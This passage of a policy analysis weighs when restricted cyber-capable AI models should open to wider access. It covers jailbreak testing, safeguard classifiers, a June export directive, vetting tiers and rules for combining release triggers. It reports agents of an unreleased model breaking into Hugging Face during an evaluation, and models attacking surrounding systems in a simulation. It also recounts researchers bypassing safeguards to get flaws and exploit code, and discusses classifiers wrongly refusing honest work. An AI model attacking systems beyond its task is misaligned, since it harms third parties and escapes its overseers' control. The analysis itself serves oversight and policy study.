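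Anthropic published evidence for its change of position. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

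Hours of failed attacks put only a loose limit on the risk. If testers find no universal jailbreak in n hours, and discoveries would come at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour (at 95% confidence). One part of the testing, an external bug bounty, found none in a little over 1,000 hours, so the rate could be as high as about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent 10,000 hours on the released model might find 30. The tests are therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but weak evidence that nobody would find one within months, and Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

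None of this explains what changed between 2 June and 9 June, because the testing had been going on for weeks. Anthropic probably settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Penn told Nolan that the company felt more confident in its guardrails, but that they might block some harmless requests at first.

### What the public did not get

After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block.

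| Category | Examples | Fable 5's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Testing defences by breaking in, developing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't | Blocks |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allows, with some mistakes |

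The advanced cyber capability is in the second row, so Anthropic did not release it. Fable 5 was a general release with safeguards, and the functions that had prompted the defender-only period remained limited to defenders.

Better safeguards alone cannot end the defender-only period, because they exist to keep those functions from the public. Anthropic expects to block high-risk requests until it has better ways to vet users and limit access to "known good actors". If vetting improves, more people will get the capability, but each will still have to pass a check. A safeguards trigger can therefore lead to guarded general release and then to wider vetted access, but not to full general release unless the developer decides that the capability no longer needs guarding.

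Public and restricted models also now differ mostly in their safeguards. On the product page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the public Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on the cyber test CyScenarioBench and rediscovered 81.3% of a set of published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could use, scored 61.7% and 78.3%. If Opus 5.5's safeguards failed completely, the public would have a slightly better hacking tool than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was restricting at the start of September.

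### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that led the company to switch off both models. The directive's ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already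 get, though it did reveal a gap in the safeguards.

The government's side is harder to assess. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The dispute may therefore have been as much about Anthropic's conduct as about the bypass. Homeland Security Newswire cites reports of a second reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. That would be a vetting failure, which better classifiers in the public model would not fix.

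Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic listed four:

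- Government testers get early access to major new models and their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier closed a gap that, on Anthropic's evidence, had given attackers no advantage, but it caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

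Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a fault in the public version. Some Glasswing members, including the international ones, were still waiting for access on 30 June. Releasing a safeguarded version to the public can therefore put defenders' access at risk. Under any rule for ending the defender-only period, a failure of the public safeguards should suspend only the public version.

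### What a developer can take back

The June episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. It can also close one account or block one kind of request, as Anthropic did with the new classifier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells companies to evaluate whether they need controls that can identify a user's nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept access open for its American users in June.

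None of these safeguards work once a model's weights are published, so strong safeguards on a hosted model are not a reason to publish its weights. A rule should treat publication as a separate decision with a much higher bar.

Withdrawing even a hosted model helps only if someone notices the misuse in time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's safety policy, argues that this is likely, because small-scale misuse would probably occur and be discovered before large-scale misuse. Anthropic makes detection easier by keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, though it admits this somewhat hurts its relationship with them. But an attacker might need the model only once, to build an exploit, and the developer would then have little to notice until victims came forward.

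A company will also hesitate to turn off a public model. Anthropic objected to recalling a product over one narrow bypass of its safeguards when hundreds of millions of people had access to it. As more customers rely on a model, its developer will tolerate more serious failures before turning it off voluntarily.

### OpenAI's route with Astra

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra under the same kind of condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI released it two days later, and the company's *Safety overview* calls it the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, with Daybreak Blue users to follow, and the specialised GPT‑6 Cyber came later for Daybreak Red.

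A model counts as Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from deploying a model at the High level, one step below Critical, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the same requirement also applies during development. For cyber capability at that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which the framework does not define.

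The framework also defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack that closed one hospital for a month would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI's safeguards address smaller harms too, but a model could meet the release condition and still help with a good deal of ordinary crime.

According to the same critique, the framework left it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. On 18 August, shortly before the release, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the top thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

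The main figure it published is that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it does not mean that safeguards prevent 91.5% of the harm. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The real chance could be lower, since the figure measures only the model's own refusals. Classifiers and monitoring add protection, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. The chance could also be higher, since attackers learn from their failures. A better test would measure how much of an attack a skilled team can complete with all the safeguards on.

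OpenAI also had to guard against harm that no user intends. In July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later built a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A classifier that looks only for malicious users could miss these attacks, so a safeguards trigger also needs to include tests of the model's own conduct.

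### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A safeguards condition depends on the developer's willingness to keep it when competitors release similar models. OpenAI's policy allows an exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but OpenAI's announcement of the policy included more conditions. OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

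GLM‑5.3, whose users can remove its safeguards, looks like the sort of release this clause is meant to cover. OpenAI, however, justified Astra's release by its own safeguards and didn't invoke the clause.

Anthropic built a similar allowance into its definition of what Fable 5 blocks. The company wants to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Once those models can find them, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix them too. As open-weight models improve, more of this work should move from the blocked category to the low-risk one. Exploit development stays blocked regardless of what other models can do.

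The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same logic. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. In one example, a jailbreak that helped a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw became public, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

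Measuring safeguards against what attackers can already get is sensible, since blocking a widely available function mostly burdens honest users. But this also makes the trigger depend partly on parity, which brings in the disputes about which models are comparable. OpenAI would at least have to announce that it had relaxed its requirements because of a rival, whereas under Anthropic's definition the boundary can move without an announcement.

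### Wider access in steps

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. It has widened access since Fable 5, partly by making the safeguards on a later public model, Opus 5, less restrictive. SecurityWeek reports that the company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but it may not scan compiled programs for them, test defences by breaking in or generate exploits.

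In August Anthropic began offering customers results from Mythos 5 without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. Claude Security customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic also planned to let security companies build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms.

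This arrangement could reach many defenders quickly, and a hospital would not need staff who know how to direct an AI model. But a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker even without an exploit. The arrangement also depends on customers scanning only code they are responsible for, but much of the world's important code is open to everyone.

Anthropic widened vetted access on 6 October, when it divided its verification programme into three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

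| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical infrastructure, plus the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users each | No target |

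All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The volunteer maintainer who has four hundred flaw reports can now apply for Defense Access with a paid plan and a government identity document, and use a Mythos model to confirm which are real. She can't use it to develop exploits without joining an organisation that qualifies for the second tier.

That extends access well beyond Glasswing's 200 or so partners, but approving even 200,000 applicants within a year would take about 550 decisions a day. Demand has already delayed the Red Team reviews. Checking applicants faster would admit more defenders, but probably also more impostors.

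Vetting also gives the developers a lot of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that a security firm's competitive advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It reviews every top-tier applicant with the US government, and this joint review may worry an electric utility outside the US that lost access to Mythos in June.

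### The cost of refusing honest work

Safeguards can look strong because they refuse a lot. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back on Opus 4.8. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so a security analyst could have nearly every session interrupted without changing it much.

Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the others will block 99 requests from attackers and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. Cutting the 5% to 0.5% would spare about 4,500 legitimate requests, but it usually means letting more attackers through unless the classifier itself improves.

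OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop tasks unrelated to security work, including long-running agent tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's API stop.

Users at least need to know when a safeguard has intervened. On 11 June Anthropic apologised for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to people suspected of trying to copy the model. If users aren't told that a safeguard has made an answer worse, they can't report mistakes and outside testers can't count them. A release condition should therefore limit both successful attacks and wrongful refusals, with refusals measured on a sample of real defensive tasks chosen by defenders.

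### Who says the safeguards are strong enough

Both companies make the final judgement themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can consult outsiders but does not need their agreement to release a model.

Safeguards have had more outside testing than most of the other triggers. AISI and several private organisations attacked Fable 5, and the US government's CAISI tested both its original safeguards and the June replacement. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but its summary doesn't give the test conditions or the number of successful attacks. Outsiders can try to jailbreak the public model and report jailbreaks through a programme Anthropic now runs, but only the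 company can see how often real attackers succeed.

Commercial pressure mostly favours declaring success early. Anthropic released Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing. The timing does not prove that money drove the decision, and Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch and accepted many wrongful refusals that annoyed paying customers. But a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to find its safeguards good enough, and a further reason to satisfy a government that can switch its products off.

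A developer could also pass a test without making the model safer. It could hire weak testers, give them too little time, or train the classifier on the exact techniques they will use. Someone who wants the restriction to continue could publicise trivial bypasses as if they were serious. A shared severity scale would make both tactics harder, as long as someone other than the developer assigns the rating. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, many of which sell AI models or have privileged access to them.

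### A standard that safeguards can meet

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued in June that if developers had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, they would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. The argument obviously serves the company's interests, but it is sound as long as every known safeguard has some weakness. In that case, a criterion that required perfect safeguards would never be met. The US government ultimately accepted less than perfection when it let Fable 5 return with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

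An achievable standard would compare the guarded model with what attackers already have. For example, an independent team might get six weeks, a fixed budget and a set of realistic targets. Half the team would use the best public models, and the other half would use the guarded model as well. The model would pass if the second group's success rate was at most five percentage points higher than the first's, over enough attempts to rule out luck. After release, the affected functions would be suspended only for a jailbreak in the top two levels of the severity scale, until the developer fixed it.

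Such a standard prevents a stall before guarded release, but not afterwards, because it doesn't oblige the developer to make the blocked cyber functions more widely available. Once most customers can use the model for their ordinary work, few will complain about the blocked functions. Only a small group will still need them, and the developer earns money by vetting the ones who can pay.

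## Combining triggers and deciding who certifies them

Safeguards alone can't determine when the public gets the functions they block, so a developer could combine several triggers. Whether that works depends on how the rule combines them and who decides whether each condition has been met.

### One case under five rules

Suppose a developer restricts a model to vetted defenders and watches four conditions for ending the restriction. A time limit expires in month 6, an open-weight model matches the restricted model in month 7, and measured exploitability falls to half its starting level in month 11. The backlog of critical flaws never clears.

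| Rule | The period ends in |
|---|---|
| Any one condition | Month 6 |
| Any two of the four | Month 7 |
| Any three of the four | Month 11 |
| All four | Never |
| All four, with a 12-month backstop | Month 12 |

Adding a condition can only bring the end of the period forward if meeting any one condition ends it, and can only delay the end if all conditions must be met. A proposal to "also consider" the backlog can therefore have opposite effects under the two rules.

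The effect of the time limit also depends on the rule. Under "any one", it sets a maximum, because the period ends by month 6 at the latest. Under "all four", it sets a minimum, because the model stays restricted until month 6 even if the other three conditions are met in month 2. Under "any two", a single measured condition is enough from month 6 onwards, because the time limit counts as the other.

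The backstop keeps the "all four" rule from delaying release indefinitely, but in this case it alone determines the release date. The developer could have replaced the four conditions with an announced 12-month limit without changing that date.

The earlier inequality roughly indicates which month is right. With its invented values and exposure still at 100, waiting is worthwhile while one attacker in five has comparable tools (80 against 18), but not once four in five do (20 against 42). If parity in month 7 causes that jump, "any two" gets the date right, "any one" is a month early and the backstop is five months late. But if many attackers can't run the open-weight model and the share rises only to half, the comparison in month 7 is 50 against 30, and "any two" is too early as well, because a rule that counts conditions gives the same date in both cases.

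### How often each rule goes wrong

Suppose instead that all four conditions are measurements. Each has a 10% chance of firing falsely, through error or gaming, and a 10% chance of never firing. If they fail independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance of a false end | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 34% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 5% | 0.4% |
| Any three | 0.4% | 5% |
| All four | 0.01% | 34% |

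Real conditions don't fail independently, so the middle rows look more attractive than they should. The backlog and exploitability both reflect exposure, and a badly chosen list of software would make both look better than they are. A developer that runs every test itself can bias all the results at once. Requiring two conditions is much safer when one concerns attackers' tools, the other concerns exposure, and different people measure them.

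The choice of rule also determines who can easily manipulate it. Someone who wants an early release needs to manipulate only the weakest condition under "any one", while "all four" favors someone who wants to keep the restriction, since blocking a single condition is enough.

### Has anyone published a combined rule?

No developer or government appears to have published a combined rule for ending restrictions on cyber capability. The White House framework might contain one, but it was still unpublished in September.

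Among researchers, Commey comes closest to combining triggers, proposing to tie a defender-first release to four milestones: tested patches, protected assets, coverage of open-source components, and support for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix. Commey would also reopen the decision before the next generation of models if any of four events occurred: new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users are removing safeguards, or failure to deploy the promised protections. Commey attaches no numbers to the milestones and doesn't specify whether defenders must reach all of them or what happens if they never do.

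Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, suggests that a government watch indicators such as how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, whether vendors patch them, and what older and open-weight models can find. He wants the government to learn from these indicators before it regulates, not to use them as release conditions. He also doubts that holding a model back for 90 days would achieve much, because Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older models and a well-designed harness to rediscover flaws that Mythos had found.

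### Who has to make the case

A rule also needs a default for when the evidence is unclear, which will be most of the time. Either the restriction lapses unless someone justifies renewing it, or it continues until someone proves that release is safe.

The best argument for letting the restriction lapse is that the people who would have to prove the model safe can't. Excluded defenders can't test it because they have no access, and a developer that profits from exclusivity can leave the question open by not testing. No amount of testing proves that nobody will misuse a model, so a strict demand for proof makes the restriction permanent. The restriction may also protect less than it seems to. Just Security argues that it only buys time, and reports that at least one group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Fortune (2026) observed in April that Anthropic was in effect deciding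 who could use one of the most advanced cyber capabilities ever developed. A private company shouldn't hold that kind of power indefinitely just because nobody has proved that the model won't be misused.

The best argument for the opposite default is that some releases are permanent. Once a developer publishes weights, other people fine-tune them, remove the safeguards, merge them with other models and upload the results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to these derivatives, and that the developer gets no feedback from them. Even a sound proof that the original is safe would therefore not cover the model attackers run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because the release cannot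 be reversed.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a safe release would bring benefits of 10 a month for a year, or 120 in all, and an unsafe one would do net harm of 50 a month. If the developer hosts the model and notices the harm after two months, it can withdraw the model and limit the loss to 100. With published weights, the loss over the year is 600. If p is the chance that the release is unsafe and L is the loss, releasing is worthwhile when

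120 × (1 − p) > L × p

That holds for the hosted model as long as p is below about 55%, and for the weights as long as p is below about 17%. The hosted figure is somewhat too high, since attackers keep any exploits they built in those two months, but the gap is large enough to justify different defaults.

Commey's larger model partly supports both sides. It compares permanent control, a defender-first window followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. With the baseline values, the window does best, but only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control does best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share rises from 2.5% where misuse by opportunists is lowest to 38% where it is highest. When Commey widens the ranges of the assumptions, permanent control does best in 32%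 of combinations. These shares reflect the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities. They do suggest that permanent restriction isn't a neutral default, and that the case for it depends mainly on how much harm opportunists would do.

### Matching conditions to stages

A developer can use different rules for the four stages of release, because the stages carry different risks and some are easier to reverse than others. One possible arrangement uses conditions from the earlier sections.

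| Stage | What opens it | If the evidence is unclear | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider vetted access | Applicants pass the checks, and the first group has had 90 days | Access widens | Close accounts |
| Guarded general release | Skilled outside testers gain little from the guarded model | The restriction stays, and the developer publishes the test results | Block functions or withdraw the model |
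| Full general release | An open-weight model matches this version, or the frozen attacker rarely succeeds | The restriction lapses in month 12 unless an outside body renews it | Restore the safeguards |
| Open weights | Attackers would gain little even from a copy without safeguards | The restriction stays | Not possible |

In the worked case, more defenders would get access in month 3, and parity would open the blocked functions to everyone in month 7. The uncleared backlog would not delay either step, although maintainers would still have good reason to work on it.

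Parity is enough for full general release here, but not for publishing the weights. ExploitGym found that models with equal scores can break different targets, so a second set of weights still gives attackers new capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which covers AI in general, also sets several conditions for each tier, including dangerous-capability tests, usage records and the system's incident history. Its most important test for open weights is whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away, a test that GLM‑5.3 would have failed.

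TechInformed reports that OpenAI's plan for the first stage, a policy of "controlled acceleration", rules out both unrestricted release and limiting access to a small, closed group. It would extend access to federal, state and local government, to companies that protect many customers, and to smaller infrastructure operators through intermediaries such as security vendors.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting only credentialed researchers download a powerful model before its weights are released openly. That would help academics, but one leak would turn it into a public release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer should therefore let researchers download a model only if a public release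 would be acceptable.

### When to tighten again

A rule that expands access to a hosted model in stages should also specify when to restrict access again. The obvious condition is a wave of attacks traced to the released capability. For example, the developer might have to suspend exploit-building for unvetted users if investigators link five serious break-ins within 30 days to exploits made with its model.

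The link between attacks and the hosted model matters because attacks can rise for other reasons. Investigators can compare an exploit found at a victim with the developer's stored conversations. They can also give the same target to the best open-weight model. If that model builds an equivalent exploit at similar cost, attackers will switch to it, and closing the hosted model would mostly hurt defenders.

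Someone has to count the attacks. IAPS recommends a Bureau of Cyber Statistics or a similar office within CISA, which could also track whether AI is increasing the number of incidents. Investigators must also be free to name the model involved. Uren criticises Australia's new Cyber Incident Review Board because the law forbids it to apportion blame. Its American counterpart described a "cascade of security failures" at Microsoft, and the company's chief executive soon told staff that security was the top priority.

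A suspension should cover only the affected functions and, unlike the one in June, exempt vetted users. It should expire after perhaps 30 days unless someone publishes reasons to extend it.

The threshold for closing access also needs to be higher than the threshold for opening it. An exploitability test with 200 attempts and a true success rate of 10% will often give results anywhere from 6% to 14%. If access opened below 10% and closed above 10%, it could open and close by chance alone. Closing it only above 20% would prevent this.

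Commey's four events are better suited to triggering a review than an automatic suspension, because they don't all call for the same response. Evidence that users are removing safeguards is a reason to tighten restrictions, while new foreign model weights are usually a reason to loosen them.

### GPT‑2, a release by judgement

OpenAI's GPT‑2 shows how a staged restriction can end without a formal rule. OpenAI announced the text generator, which was very weak by today's standards, in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, explains that it withheld the larger versions for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months.

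| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In August, OpenAI planned to release the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. It didn't say how much misuse would be enough to change it.

In November, OpenAI said it was going ahead partly because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a survey by Cornell researchers in which readers rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the final step seemed to add little. Other groups had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to provide a test case of a full staged release.

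Some of OpenAI's findings counted against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT‑2 to produce propaganda. In August OpenAI had thought that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but in November its own detector was only about 95% accurate. None of these findings was tied to a formal condition for release, so OpenAI could weigh them as it liked. Comparing each version only with the one before it also makes every increase look small. The medium model had scored 6.07, and the increase from that score to the largest model's was more than four times the one OpenAI cited.

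Outsiders had meanwhile weakened the restriction. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT‑2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience in language modelling reproduced the withheld version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students published the weights before OpenAI did. But *Addendum*, a post about another attempt, reports that the copy performed significantly worse than the original even though their technical details were nearly identical.

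GPT‑2 is a limited comparison for cyber models. Nobody had to patch anything before it came out, and its feared harms were vague, whereas a working exploit does obvious damage. Copying Mythos would also cost far more than the $50,000 it took to copy GPT‑2. Finally, OpenAI alone decided to end GPT‑2's staged release by publishing the weights, the one step a developer can't undo.

OpenAI could look for real misuse of the public 774-million-parameter version before taking the next step, and that part of the method does carry over. Public use gives better evidence than a quiet period when only a vetted group has the model. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

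### Who could certify the conditions

OpenAI certified its own decision in 2019, and developers still mostly certify their own. They have the model, the usage logs and the best knowledge of their safeguards, but they also have money at stake.

The game built by Landolt and colleagues shows one way this can distort the decision. The developer picks the window that maximises defenders' welfare minus its own cost of delay. It sensibly chooses 12 weeks when defenders have one vulnerability to deal with and 24 when they have two. But it also chooses a shorter window when its cost of delay rises, although nothing about security has changed.

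Delay always has a downside for the developer in that game. In practice, Commey observes, restricted access can also earn money. A company that can sell a guarded model to everyone and the unguarded functions to vetted customers has a reason to declare early that its safeguards are strong and to delay opening the unguarded functions to everyone else. Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in 2026 fit this pattern, although honest caution would produce the same pattern.

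The UK's AISI has no product to sell and has tested most of the models in question, but it depends on developers for access to closed models, so it may hesitate to embarrass those developers.

US agencies are better able than anyone else on the list to combine technical tests with intelligence about what attackers already have. IAPS wants CAISI, CISA, the NSA and the Department of Energy to evaluate models together. Spreading the work would help, because each agency has its own interests. The NSA, which runs the classified test of frontier models, also breaks into foreign computers and may not mind if some flaws stay unpatched. Political pressure is another problem. Uren notes that the White House reportedly opposed giving Mythos to another 70 companies in the spring, but it said nothing about GPT‑5.5, which anyone could buy and which AISI's tests suggested might be better at cyber tasks.

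Commercial testers such as Irregular are experts at attacking real systems. Irregular's assessment of GPT‑6 Astra leaves out the details of newly found flaws, since some may still be unpatched. Irregular also praises OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security", which may be fair, but a firm that hopes to test the next model has an incentive not to criticize its developer.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result. Such a board could also choose and pay the testers.

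Software maintainers know best whether a fix works and how people use their program. They can certify that they have shipped a patch, but most can't judge what an attacker could do with a model they have never used. Maintainers may also want a longer restriction if they are overloaded, or a shorter one if they lack access to the model.

| Certifier | What it can certify best | What it should publish |
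|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often users misuse the hosted model | All test results, including failures, and its income from restricted access |
| UK AISI | Safeguards and simulated attacks | Budgets, number of attempts and any limits the developer set |
| US agencies | Which attackers already have comparable tools | The criteria, the decision and an unclassified summary of the reasons |
| Commercial testers | Exploitability of real systems | Who paid, who could edit the report, and scores for each type of target |
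| Software maintainers | Repairs to their own programs | Dates of each report and patch, and the share of users who have updated |

No party in the table can certify every condition well. Under this division, each party could certify the conditions it can observe, and a board with no income from the model could then apply the rule. The board would need to set the thresholds before it saw any results.

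Its decision should come with a document that outsiders can check later. Commey outlines a document that lists the period the decision covers, the groups it affects, each group's estimated chance of having the capability with and without release, the evidence, and what would reopen the question. For example, if it includes a prediction that most hospitals will have patched by March, outsiders can check in April whether they did.

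Some of the evidence, such as intelligence reports and details of unpatched flaws, has to stay secret at first. The board can publish a hash of the full file on the day it decides and release the parts about flaws once patches are in place. Until then, at least two certifiers should see the whole file, and the developer should not choose both of them.
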